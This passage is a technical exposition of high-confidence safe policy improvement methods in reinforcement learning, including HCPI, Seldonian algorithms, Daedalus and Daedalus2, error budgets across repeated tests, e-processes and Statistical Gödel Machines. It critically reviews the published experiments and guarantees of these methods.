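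Theocharous and colleagues faced a similar choice with the banks' data, which came from a policy that picked offers at random. Their new policy showed its top-ranked offer with probability 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the others. They found that a larger random share made the policy's performance easier to estimate but moved the policy closer to random choice and further from the best policy available.

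These measures reduce overfitting but don't eliminate it. Thomas reports that in some preliminary tests, the search still often predicted that its candidate would pass the safety test, but the candidate then failed.

### How much data one update took

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI without cross-validation on Mountain Car with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, running 100 trials at each size. With 200 trajectories, the t-test and BCa versions reached an average return of about 0.6, on a scale where the best policies come close to 1. The version with the CI approach, the only one with an exact guarantee, needed 900 trajectories to produce an improvement. With 5,000, all three versions found an optimal policy.

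The figure of 900 is rough because the experiment included no sizes between 200 and 900. Thomas and colleagues add that the CI approach needed 400 trajectories with cross-validation, although they do not show those results. With 400 trajectories, the training set contains only 80, so limiting overfitting could plausibly make a large difference.

For his dissertation, Thomas repeated the experiment with better estimators, using shifted per-decision importance sampling for the CI approach and weighted per-decision importance sampling for BCa. The BCa version now improved the Mountain Car policy with as few as 50 trajectories, while the CI version needed hundreds. With 5,000 trajectories, every trial returned a new policy.

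Thomas also used a simplified four-by-four grid with a reward of −1 per step, at most 10 steps, and an initial policy with an expected return of 0.22. With 50 trajectories, only BCa with cross-validation ever changed the policy, while all versions improved it with 700. Cross-validation greatly helped the CI approach but made the BCa results slightly worse at 700 trajectories. He argues that overfitting was no longer a problem there, so limiting the search only excluded some good policies.

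Advertising needs more data because clicks are rare. Theocharous and colleagues describe a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. In it, 31 numbers summarize what is known about a user, and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement at each of 20 steps. If the policy chooses at random, only about 0.38% of steps bring a click. If the steps were independent, about 93% of trajectories would contain no clicks.

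In the dissertation's advertising experiment, Thomas ran HCPI with 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 100,000 trajectories. He concludes that both the exact and the approximate versions reliably find improvements with data from a few thousand users, and that the approximate version can do so with 1,000. However, his plotted results begin at 10,000 trajectories, so they do not support the claims about smaller amounts. Needing 10,000 would still be realistic for the advertising company, which records that many in about three days.

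The experiment is also too small to check the error rate. To limit computing time, Thomas averaged the results over 10 trials and did not use cross-validation above 30,000 trajectories. An algorithm that returned a bad policy in 20% of runs would still have an 11% chance of making no errors in 10 trials. A proof supports the 5% limit for the exact version, but not for the approximate version.

### Constraints other than expected return

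The same design can enforce requirements unrelated to the average return. A hospital might want a new dosing policy to keep the average number of dangerous lows in blood sugar below a limit, and a bank might want a lending rule to make similar errors for men and women. Philip Thomas and colleagues presented a general framework for such requirements in *Science* in 2019, and they call algorithms of this kind Seldonian.

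The user writes a requirement as a function g of the solution θ, which may be a policy or any other learned rule, so that g(θ) is above zero when the behavior is undesirable. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr( it returns a solution θ with g(θ) > 0 ) ≤ δ.

HCPI is the special case in which g(π) = ρ₋ − ρ(π). In general, the test computes an upper confidence bound on g from the test set and accepts the candidate only if this bound is at most zero. As in HCPI, the algorithm may return no solution.

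A user can impose several requirements without making each test stricter. Suppose a candidate must pass three tests, each at level δ, and it violates one of the requirements. The algorithm accepts it only if it passes the test for that requirement, which happens with probability at most δ. Extra requirements add chances to reject a candidate, unlike extra candidates, which add chances to accept a bad one.

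*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early account of the framework, distinguishes three strengths of guarantee. A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of undesirable behavior at or below δ. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm keeps it at or below approximately δ, much like the semi-safe versions of HCPI. The weakest guarantee is only that nobody else could use the same data to show with high confidence that the solution violates the requirement. This protects the user from a charge of negligence, but it reverses the burden of proof. With ten records, one can show hardly anything with high confidence, so almost any solution would be acceptable.

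The 2017 paper favors quasi-Seldonian algorithms. One of its examples is a pair of regression algorithms that limit a measure of discrimination, and it concludes that exact algorithms like the stricter of the two tend to need too much data to be practical. Thomas had been more optimistic about exact guarantees in his dissertation two years earlier, based on results from Mountain Car and the advertising simulator. Both judgments can be right because they concern different problems, which suggests that whether an exact guarantee is practical has to be worked out for each application.

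*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies constraints of this type to language models that learn from people's judgments of their answers. If a second model, trained on human labels, scores how harmful each answer is, a confidence bound on the average score does not account for that model's scoring errors, just as HCPI's test does not check whether the reward was well chosen.

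### Testing several candidates on the same data

If the single candidate fails the test, a slightly more cautious policy might have passed. Thomas mentions, but did not try, testing k candidates at an error level of δ/k each. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it keeps the probability of at least one wrong acceptance to at most k × δ/k = δ. It works with both exact and approximate bounds, provided that the choice of all k candidates does not depend on the test set.

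The correction makes each test stricter, but the strictness grows slowly with k. In the CI approach, the correction replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). At δ = 0.05, five candidates widen the term that depends on the variance by about 20%, and 1,000 candidates widen it by about 70%. Whether the extra candidates justify a stricter test depends on how different they are. Five nearly identical policies would mostly pass or fail together, so the extra four would add little.

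*Policy Learning with Abstention* uses this approach for problems with a single decision between two treatments. It produces candidates ranging from bold to cautious by learning policies that can abstain from choosing a treatment for some patients. During learning, the reward for abstaining is the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.

The method first uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and others that are nearly as good. For each of these others, it creates a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best policy. It then uses the other half of the training data to choose the version with the highest value, including the bonus. Finally, it replaces every abstention with whatever the baseline policy would do. The resulting candidate departs from the baseline only for patients on whom the selected policies agree.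 A larger bonus leads to more abstentions, which keeps the candidate closer to the baseline.

Abstention applies caution more selectively than HCPI's mixing, which moves all action probabilities toward the initial policy by the same proportion, however strong the evidence about a particular patient. Abstention can adopt the new treatment fully where the evidence is clear and leave other patients' treatment unchanged.

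The test also differs from HCPI's in that it bounds the difference in performance between the candidate and the baseline policy, instead of comparing the candidate with a fixed number. Patients whom both policies would treat the same way contribute zero to the estimated difference, which removes much of the noise. Suppose half of all patients recover, the recorded treatments were assigned by coin flip, and the candidate changes the treatment of one patient in ten. The variance of a single patient's contribution is 0.75 for the candidate's estimated recovery rate, but only about 0.2 for the estimated difference. Estimating the difference with the same precision therefore requires about a quarter as much data.

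*Policy Learning with Abstention* used five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, in its experiments. It tested the resulting candidates from the smallest bonus to the largest and returned the first whose lower bound on the improvement was above zero. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, each test has an error level of 1%. Its margin is 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64, so a given candidate needs about twice as much data to pass.

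The paper compared the abstention method with two versions of HCPI, one using finite-sample confidence intervals and one using a t-test, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. The data were synthetic, with 100 repetitions for each setting. With 500 patients or fewer, the simpler method did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain among the policies it accepted. Its mistake rate was at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions.

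The comparison with the t-test version of HCPI is more informative than the one with the finite-sample version, because the t-test version and the abstention method both rely on a normal approximation. The finite-sample version applies a stricter test, so it should accept fewer policies even with equally good candidates. The abstention method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. The experiments involved a single decision with known treatment probabilities, so they did not test the method on the heavy-tailed weights of long trajectories, where the normal approximation is least reliable.

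The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when candidates are similar, because it allows for the worst case, in which their errors never coincide. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* avoids some of this excess strictness. Its candidates are values of N, the number of answers the language model produces. The best of 64 answers and the best of 128 are often the same, so the estimates for these two values tend to be wrong in the same direction.

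The method measures this overlap with a multiplier bootstrap. For each logged prompt and each N, it computes an estimated improvement over using a single answer. It then multiplies every prompt's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number for all values of N. This imitates the chance errors in the estimates while preserving the tendency of similar candidates to err together. For each set of random numbers, the method records the largest standardized error over all values of N. The 95th percentile of these maxima, c, determines the lower bounds:

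estimated improvement − c × standard error

All the bounds hold at once with a probability of about 95%, so the method can choose the N with the highest bound and test it on the same data. This is valid because the list of values is fixed in advance and the bounds account for the search over it. HCPI searches a continuous range of policies, for which simultaneous bounds are much harder to obtain.

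The paper tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, with three language models and two scoring functions. The average score of the chosen answer kept rising with N, but the share of correct answers could peak and then fall, because the scoring function measures correctness imperfectly. In one such case, always using the largest N, 256, often gave worse results than using a single answer. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy did so less often, and choosing N by the lower bound did so least often.

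The paper's synthetic experiments also show that an asymptotic guarantee can fall short in practice. At N = 256, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 88.7% of runs with importance weights alone, and in 94.0% with the doubly robust estimator that the method uses.

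## Repeated updates: which data Daedalus keeps and which it discards

HCPI ends after one test. A week later, the advertising company has another 25,000 episodes as well as the old ones, and can run the method again. Reusing the old training data doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the proof holds however the candidate is chosen from the training data. Reusing the old test data may violate the proof's requirement that the candidate be chosen without them, because after the first update they may have influenced which policy ran, what data it produced and which candidate came next.

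Thomas and colleagues offer two versions of the repeated method. Daedalus discards test data at certain points, while Daedalus2 keeps all of it.

### One round of Daedalus

Daedalus maintains a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy π₀. The training and test sets start empty, unless the owner already has some trajectories. Besides ρ₋ and δ, the user chooses β, the number of trajectories to record in each round. A round has five steps:

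1. Daedalus uses the training set to predict the expected return of every policy on the list, by weighted importance sampling, and picks the policy with the highest prediction.
2. It runs this policy for β trajectories.
3. It adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set.
4. It searches for one candidate using the whole training set, and computes the candidate's lower bound from the whole test set, exactly as HCPI does.
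5. If the bound reaches ρ₋ and the candidate's predicted return is higher than that of every listed policy, the candidate joins the list and Daedalus empties the test set. Otherwise the list and the test set stay as they are.

With β = 100, each round adds 20 trajectories to the training set and 80 to the test set. If candidates join the list in rounds 3 and 5, the sets have these sizes at the time of each test:

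| Round | Candidate joins the list | Training set | Test set, Daedalus | Test set, Daedalus2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | no | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | yes | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| 4 | no | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| 5 | yes | 100 | 160 | 400 |
| 6 | no | 120 | 80 | 480 |

A candidate can pass the safety test but not be added to the list because a listed policy has a higher predicted return. Daedalus then keeps the test set, as it does after a failed test.

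The comparison of predictions matters because ρ₋ usually stays at an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If the current policy's expected return has reached 0.60 and ρ₋ is 0.32, a candidate with a true expected return of 0.35 counts as good, so the safety test does not protect against this loss. Comparing predictions makes such a drop less likely, but at no stated confidence level. The user can instead raise ρ₋ as the policy improves, which makes later tests harder to pass.

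The list also lets Daedalus return to an older policy. If a new policy does worse than predicted, its predicted return should fall once its trajectories enter the training set, so an older policy can replace it in a later round. Wrongly accepting a policy still counts as an error in the guarantee, even if the policy is later replaced.

### Why a rejection leaves the test set usable

After a rejection, Daedalus tests the next candidate partly on trajectories that it has already used. Each test has an error probability of at most δ, so the probability of an error across two tests can reach 2δ. HCPI's error rate can rise to 2δ for the same reason if it tests a second candidate on the same test set.

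To see why the bound of δ holds for each test, suppose that every candidate so far has failed. The list has not changed, so only the training data have determined which policy runs next. That policy produces new training data, which determine the next candidate together with the old training data, so the test data have affected neither the policy that runs nor the next candidate.

A proof can compare the real run with an imaginary one in which Daedalus never adds a policy to its list, even if a candidate passes its test. In the imaginary run, the candidate in round j depends only on training data. The test trajectories are therefore a fair sample for judging it, and if it is bad, it passes with probability at most δ. The two runs are identical until a candidate first joins the list in the real run. If this first happens in round j and the candidate is bad, then the same bad candidate also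 passes in round j of the imaginary run, which has probability at most δ.

The bound for several updates follows by addition. With Eₖ again standing for a wrong acceptance in round k,

Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₖ) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(Eₖ) ≤ kδ.

The first inequality holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Since no probability exceeds 1, Thomas writes the bound as min{1, kδ} in his dissertation, and Theocharous and colleagues print the same formula. The 2015 conference paper has min{1, 2δ}, evidently a misprint, since it would give the same bound for a hundred updates as for two. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 10% for two updates and 50% for ten, and from twenty updates on it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 5%, the owner needs an error budget that gives each test only a share of that 5%.

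Thomas adds that the per-update guarantee can apply to the last of several rounds. A manager who cares only about this Sunday's decision can use δ regardless of how many updates came before.

This is right as long as no policy has joined the list. After that, the chance of accepting a bad policy in a given round may exceed δ. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the first candidate is good and passes half of the time. If it passes, the second round uses a fresh test set, and a bad second candidate gets through in at most 5% of these runs, or 2.5% of all runs. If it fails, the old test data stay. The argument with the imaginary run then limits wrong acceptances to 5% of *all* runs, which could be as many as 10% of the runs in which the first candidate failed. The worst-case total for the second round is therefore 7.5% of all runs.

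The error probability would come near this worst case only if the second candidate looked good mainly when the first looked bad. That can happen if one policy favors advertisement A and the other favors B, because a sample with unusually few sessions showing A has unusually many showing B. Thomas states the per-update bound in words and does not work through this case. If Daedalus emptied the test set after every test, passed or failed, each test would have an error probability of at most δ regardless of earlier results. The bounds of δ per update and kδ for the run would then hold without qualification, but a method that needs several weeks of data to confirm an improvement would never accumulate enough.

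### Daedalus2 and the influence of old test data

For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. (Deleting line 11 of the conference paper's pseudocode produces Daedalus2. The paper gives the line number as 12, which only closes the "if" block, and Theocharous and colleagues correct this.) Daedalus2 also uses the training and test sets together to predict which listed policy will perform best and whether a candidate would beat it.

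Reusing test data from the early rounds becomes a problem once a candidate passes the test and joins the list. Those data helped determine which policy runs next, and that policy's trajectories enter the training set, where they help determine the next candidate. The same early data are then among the data used to test that candidate.

Suppose advertisement B has a true average return of 0.30, below the baseline of 0.32, but its sessions in the first test set average 0.36 by chance. A policy that shows B more often passes the test because of this luck and runs in the second round. The new records are mostly of B, so they give tight lower bounds for policies that show B even more, and the next candidate is likely to be one of these. If B's sessions in the second round average 0.30, pooling equal numbers of old and new sessions gives B an average of 0.33, still above the baseline. Daedalus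 would have discarded the first-round sessions and used 0.30.

If old test data influenced the choice of a candidate policy, the weighted returns from those data may overstate the policy's performance on average, and the lower bound on its performance may be wrong with probability greater than δ.

Thomas and colleagues accept this bias for two reasons. First, old test data have limited influence on later candidates. Thomas points out that the data yield a single yes-or-no result, which affects the next candidate only by changing the policy that collects data. Second, the test set keeps growing. In round 6 of the example above, Daedalus2 tests its candidate on 480 trajectories and Daedalus on 80. If the weighted returns vary equally in both sets, Daedalus's margin between the estimate and the lower bound is about 2.4 times as wide.

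The second reason is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the test set in Daedalus as always having size β, but in its pseudocode the test set grows until a candidate joins the list. So an owner whose candidates keep failing loses nothing by using Daedalus. The disadvantage appears only after a success, when Daedalus has to collect a new test set almost from scratch.

They also expect the excessive caution of the CI approach to far outweigh the bias. That seems plausible for the CI approach but does not apply to BCa. The gamma distribution test showed that BCa has no excess caution to offset an additional bias, and BCa is also the version that changes policies soonest.

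The other modification gives the old test data more influence. Daedalus2 uses the test trajectories to predict the returns of the listed policies, so these data can change which policy runs even in a round when it accepts no new policy. Thomas calls this additional dependence minor. He may well be right, since the data can still only select one policy from a short list, but neither he nor the conference paper derives a bound on the resulting error rate.

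Counting possible histories gives a crude limit on the probability of accepting a bad candidate. If we ignore the use of test data in predictions, the data influence later candidates only through the test results. The second round then has two possible candidates, one after an acceptance and one after a rejection. A bad candidate can get through only if at least one of the two would wrongly pass, which has a probability of at most 2δ. The third round has four possible histories and a limit of 4δ, and at δ = 0.05 the limit exceeds 1 by the sixth round. The true error rate is probably far lower, but we can't show that by counting histories.

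According to the later paper *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which discusses robots that take part in their own improvement, reusing test feedback adaptively requires either fresh evidence or a correction. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) obtain a valid correction for a fixed test set by returning only the decisions to the search and dividing the error budget among all possible decision histories. Daedalus2 has no such correction, and its test set is not fixed, because earlier results affect which policies collect the later test trajectories.

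Thomas and colleagues' exact safety guarantee for Daedalus2 with the CI approach covers only the period up to the first change of policy. Until then, π₀ collects every trajectory, so the test data do not influence the candidates, and the argument for Daedalus applies. The owner therefore has a proven error limit for each attempt to replace the original system, including the one that succeeds. For every later replacement, the limit depends on the assumption that the bias is small.

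Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, describe their single-policy comparison method as closest to Daedalus2. Like Daedalus2, it accumulates test data, but its baseline rises as the deployed policies improve. The method computes that baseline from the test set too, so old test data affect both sides of the comparison.

### What the experiments measured

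Thomas and colleagues tested Daedalus2 on the simplified four-by-four grid, Mountain Car and the advertising simulator, using all three lower bounds, with and without cross-validation. After each policy change, they simulated the new policy thousands of times to estimate its expected return and check whether accepting it had been a mistake.

| Domain | β | Longest run plotted | Trials | Measured error rate |
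|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 1,400 trajectories | 100 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 900 trajectories | 100 | below 0.6% |
| Advertising | 50 to 500, rising during the run | 3,000 trajectories | 10 | 0 |

These values of β were chosen to limit computing time. According to the paper, β would ideally be 1, so that every new trajectory could lead to an improvement. But a smaller β means more tests, which weakens the guarantee for the whole run. A run of 900 trajectories has 18 tests at β = 50, so kδ is 0.9. At β = 1 it has 900 tests and kδ is 45, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

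Repeated updates used the data better than a single update. On Mountain Car with 200 trajectories, HCPI reached an average return of about 0.6 with the t-test and BCa, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same two bounds. At β = 50, Daedalus2 had four chances to update within those 200 trajectories. Each accepted policy then collected data from better parts of the problem. This data contained more information about still better policies than trajectories from the initial policy did, which made it possible to confirm them.

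This gain comes from updating repeatedly, and Daedalus would get it too. Neither the conference paper nor the dissertation compares results for Daedalus and Daedalus2, so the experiments don't show how much Daedalus2 gains from its larger test sets, or how many extra errors they cause.

The CI versions needed the most trajectories, as they had for a single update, while the BCa versions could find improvements with as few as 50. Cross-validation helped at the start, when the training set was small. Thomas and colleagues stopped using it after the first accepted policy to save computing time, and keeping it for the entire run brought little further improvement. Off-policy evaluation is known to become unreliable in some cases as policies get closer to always choosing the same action, but they looked for this problem and saw no sign of it.

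For his dissertation, Thomas repeated the experiments with the better estimators. In the advertising simulator, he set β to 25,000, or one week of traffic. Over 100,000 episodes, or about a month of traffic, Daedalus2 found significantly better policies. This is encouraging, but a run of that length includes only four updates, so it provides little evidence about the error rate over a year of updates.

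The measured error rates are far below the permitted 5%, but they are weaker evidence than they look. In Mountain Car, the rate of up to 0.6% must be the share of individual tests with an error, because one bad run in 100 would be 1%. With 18 tests in each run, up to about 11% of runs could have contained an error. In advertising, ten trials are again too few to check the error rate.

A more serious weakness is that Daedalus probably had few bad candidates to accept in these problems. In the grid, the initial policy had an expected return of 0.22, which left much room for improvement, and ρ₋ stayed near that value throughout. The bias from old test data can matter only after the first policy change. By then the policy in use was already better than the initial policy, but a later candidate counted as an error only if it was worse than the initial policy. Low error rates in three domains under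 these conditions do not show that the bias is harmless elsewhere.

A more demanding experiment would set ρ₋ just above the best achievable return, so that every acceptance is an error, or raise ρ₋ to the level of the current policy after each update. Starting from a nearly optimal policy would also help, because most changes would make it worse. Running both Daedalus and Daedalus2 on such a problem would directly measure the effect of the old test data.

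### Testing costs before each release

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar loop with a different test. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward and one or more costs, with a limit on the expected total of each cost. In their main example, a cart on a track balances a pole. The pole must never fall or hit a hanging obstacle, and the cart must stay within the track's limits. Each requirement has its own cost, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so each expected cost is roughly the probability of violating that requirement, with later violations counting somewhat less.

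In each round, the algorithm records trajectories under the current policy and estimates its costs. It divides the data into a training set and a test set, and improves a copy of the policy, the candidate, by gradient steps on the training set. Before releasing the candidate, it computes an upper confidence bound on every cost from importance-weighted test data, using Student's t-test. It releases the candidate only if every bound is at or below its threshold, which may be a fixed limit or the estimated cost of the current policy. If a bound is too high, the algorithm trains the same candidate further and tests it again, up to L times. If the candidate still fails, the algorithm keeps the current policy. A second version trains the candidate on simulated trajectories from a learned model of the environment, but still applies the test before release.

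The test covers only costs, so a released policy may earn less reward than the one it replaces. HCPI, by contrast, protects the average return but does not check individual requirements.

Berducci and Grosu divide δ by the number of costs to limit the total error to δ. With three costs and δ = 0.05, each test has an error level of 1.67%. This is stricter than necessary for one candidate, because adding requirements does not call for a correction. Repeated attempts on the same test set do call for one, and the proof does not include it. As the argument with the imaginary run shows, each attempt can add up to 1.67 percentage points to the error probability, so ten attempts could bring it to 16.7%. With three costs, the stricter level keeps the total error within δ for up to three attempts.

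The proof also treats the estimated cost of the current policy as its true cost. If the estimate is too high, a worse policy can meet the threshold.

Importance sampling is riskier for costs than for returns. With long trajectories, its estimates are usually too low, which makes a lower bound on the return too cautious but an upper bound on the cost too optimistic. Actions that the current policy never takes also make the estimates too low.

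Even without large weights, the t-test can fail when violations are rare. Suppose a candidate behaves almost like the current policy, so all weights are close to 1. The limit on violations is 2% of episodes, the candidate's true rate is 3%, and the test set has 50 trajectories. The test set has a 22% chance of containing no violations. If it contains none, the weighted costs and their sample standard deviation are all zero, so the upper bound is zero and the candidate passes. A bound designed for rare events would avoid this error, but would need more data before any candidate could pass.

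The pseudocode leaves unclear whether the algorithm keeps old data. Each round adds its trajectories to a common store that the algorithm never empties, but the update routine treats all its data as coming from the current policy. If the store does keep everything, the routine splits old and new data afresh in each round. Trajectories that trained the current policy could then end up in the test set for its successor, which starts as a copy of that policy. This dependence would be much more direct than the one in Daedalus2, where trajectories never move between the training and test sets.

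The experiments compared the version without a learned model with an ordinary policy-gradient method, which makes the same kind of updates without a safety test. Both methods started from a random policy and had to learn to keep a cart near a target and its pole balanced for 200 steps. At a learning rate of 0.025, both steadily raised the return and lowered the cost, and the ordinary method was faster. At 0.25, the ordinary method's cost swung widely from one update to the next. With the safety test, learning was slower but much steadier, and the expected cost fell throughout, apart from small fluctuations in its estimates. The high learning rate produced many harmful updates, so this was in one respect a better trial of a safety test than the Daedalus experiments, where bad candidates were probably rare. But Berducci and Grosu ran each setting only five times and did not report how often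 a policy with a higher cost passed the test.

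## How errors and small losses add up over many updates

Testing one candidate policy a week means running 52 safety tests a year. In that time, the policy in use can get worse even if every test works as intended. Some bad candidates will pass by chance, and if the test tolerates a small loss at each update, those losses can add up to a large one.

At δ = 0.05, the bound kδ on the probability of at least one wrong acceptance reaches 100% after 20 tests. That bound is a worst case, but the probability is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if all 20 candidates are bad and each independently has a 5% chance of passing. Over 52 tests, it is 93%. The true probability is lower if many candidates are good, because accepting a good candidate is not an error, or if many are so bad that they almost never pass. An owner rarely knows how many candidates fall just short of the baseline, so a guarantee has to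 cover the case where all of them do.

### Dividing an error budget among the tests

To get a run-wide guarantee, the owner can treat δ as an error budget for the whole run. The k-th test gets its own error level α_k, and the levels may sum to at most δ. If the owner knows that there will be K tests, each can get δ/K. If the run has no fixed end, the levels have to shrink fast enough for an infinite number of them to stay within the budget. One choice is

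α_k = δ / [k(k+1)].

Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighboring terms cancel when we add the levels up:

α₁ + … + α_K = δ[(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/K − 1/(K+1))] = δ[1 − 1/(K+1)] < δ.

With Eₖ again standing for a wrong acceptance at test k, the run-wide guarantee follows:

Pr(E₁ or E₂ or …) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ.

The tests don't have to be independent, but each must have an error probability of at most α_k given everything before it, including the results of earlier tests. Testing every candidate on fresh data meets this condition.

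Daedalus does not meet this condition because it keeps its test set after a rejection. A two-level error budget would solve this, since each stretch between two acceptances starts with an empty test set. The i-th stretch could get δ/[i(i+1)], and the m-th test within it could get 1/[m(m+1)] of that amount. The argument with the imaginary run then limits the error probability of each stretch to its share, and the shares sum to at most δ.

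A budget makes later tests very strict. At δ = 0.05, the tenth test has an error level of only 0.00045. The table shows how much more data a test needs than one at 0.05 to keep the same margin between estimate and lower bound. The t-test figures assume large samples, and the CI-approach figures assume an unchanged cut-off.

| Test | Error level | t-test margin, in standard errors | Data needed, t-test | Data needed, CI approach |
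|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 1.96 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 2.39 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 3.32 | 4.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 52nd | 0.000018 | 4.13 | 6.3 times | 3.1 times |

If the owner instead divides the budget equally among 52 tests, every t-test needs about 3.6 times as much data. This makes early improvements harder to confirm and later ones easier.

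The CI approach loses less than the t-test because its margin is already wide at 0.05. It is also safer at these error levels, because a level of 0.00045 depends on the far tail of the sample mean's distribution, where the approximations behind the t-test and BCa are least reliable. With 2,000 resamples, BCa's lower bound before any adjustment would be about the lowest of the 2,000 means.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

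Suppose a candidate nearly passes after a week, and the owner wants to collect a few more days of data and test it again. With a t-test or the CI approach, each extra test gives a bad candidate another chance to pass, so it uses up more of the error budget.

An e-process avoids this. It is a running measure of the evidence against the claim that the candidate is bad. It starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the candidate is bad, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the owner decides to stop. The wealth of the imaginary gambler in the betting-based bounds is an example. Ville's inequality then limits how often a bad candidate can produce strong evidence:

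Pr(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. The expected wealth on stopping is at least p/α but cannot exceed 1, so p is at most α. The owner can therefore check the evidence every day and accept the candidate on the first day it reaches 1/α. Extending a test in this way uses none of the error budget, whereas testing a new candidate uses some.

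With a smaller α, the gambler needs to win more. The target is $20 at α = 0.05 and $2,200 at the smaller α used for the tenth test. If the gambler bets a fifth of their wealth each time at even odds, reaching $20 takes 17 wins in a row and reaching $2,200 takes 43.

The same method gives an exact comparison between a candidate and the current policy if the current policy recorded the trajectories. For each trajectory, let X = (w − 1)R, where w is the importance weight and R is the return. The expected value of wR is the candidate's performance and the expected value of R is the current policy's, so the expected value of X is the difference between them. X is never below −1, however large the weights get. Multiplying the wealth by 1 + λX after each trajectory, with λ between 0 and 1, therefore keeps it nonnegative. If the candidate is no better than the current policy, the wealth does not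 grow on average.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites its own code once it has a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget.

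In this method, any search procedure may propose a change to a model, a training procedure or a piece of code. The system freezes the candidate and the current version, reserves α_k from the budget, and only then collects evaluation data. It installs the candidate if the test passes at level α_k. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their α_k, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

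Wu and colleagues prove the run-wide bound above. If every test is valid given the past and the levels sum to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. Each candidate must beat the version in use, so with probability at least 1 − δ, performance on the chosen measure never falls during the run. They do not claim a new statistical tool, and they credit earlier work on medical software and online testing that gave the same kind of guarantee.

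One experiment tested updates to a program that computes integrals numerically. Each candidate changed how finely the program divided an interval, and performance was the share of 36 problems it solved within a given tolerance. The experiment had 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. A screening rule that accepted any candidate with a better average on eight sampled problems made at least one wrong acceptance in 76.5% of trials, and each of these trials included a change that lowered performance. The error budget led to no wrong acceptances, and the final share of solved problems rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it required about 8.9 times as many evaluations as the screening rule.

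The comparison shows that a proper test helps, but not that the budget does. Testing every candidate at a plain 5% level also produced no errors in 2,000 trials, reached the same final performance, and used 7.5% fewer evaluations than testing with the budget. At a stricter tolerance, even the screening rule made no errors, and all three methods reached the same final performance.

A second set of experiments used artificial candidates with known effects. Plain 5% tests wrongly accepted at least one candidate in 3.35% to 3.95% of trials, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for tests with the budget. Nearly all of this difference came from candidates that changed nothing. The plain tests accepted a harmful candidate in at most one of the 2,000 trials in each setting, and the budgeted tests never did.

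These rates are far below the 87% chance of at least one error in 40 independent tests that each have a 5% error rate. About 12 of the 40 candidates in a trial had no effect, and only 31% of these passed a preliminary screening, so on average the betting test had fewer than four chances per trial to accept one. The test also made errors less often than its nominal level allows. An owner whose candidates all perform about as well as the baseline would see higher error rates.

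The budgeted tests also rejected useful changes. In the setting where candidates improved performance by 0.05 or 0.10, plain tests accepted 1.30 improvements per trial and budgeted tests accepted 0.32. The total performance gain was 0.121 with plain tests and 0.031 with budgeted tests. In the settings with improvements of up to 0.25, the budget reduced the total gain by only about 4%.

Wu and colleagues include older reinforcement learning examples on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and LunarLander, where a program lands a spacecraft. The average gain on LunarLander was positive, but the lower bounds in both examples stayed below zero, and they do not count either as a certified improvement. In their one full learning run, they trained an image classifier and tried to change it twice. The first change passed with a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the second failed. Two attempts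 can show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

### Why updates become rarer

The error budget reduces the power of later tests, their probability of accepting a candidate that really is better. Wu and colleagues calculated this power for a candidate with a gain of 0.10, using at most 512 observations that each equal +1 or −1. They also calculated the highest power any test could reach with the same data and error level.

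| Test | Error level | Power of their test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Their test is weak partly because it always bets a fifth of the gambler's wealth, which is slightly too much for such a small gain, so the wealth tends to stagnate even though the odds are favorable. Splitting the money among several bets, some much smaller, did not help at the tenth test, where the power was only 1.7%. But a better test could not have prevented the decline in power, since the highest possible power also falls by four fifths between a plain 5% test and the tenth budgeted one.

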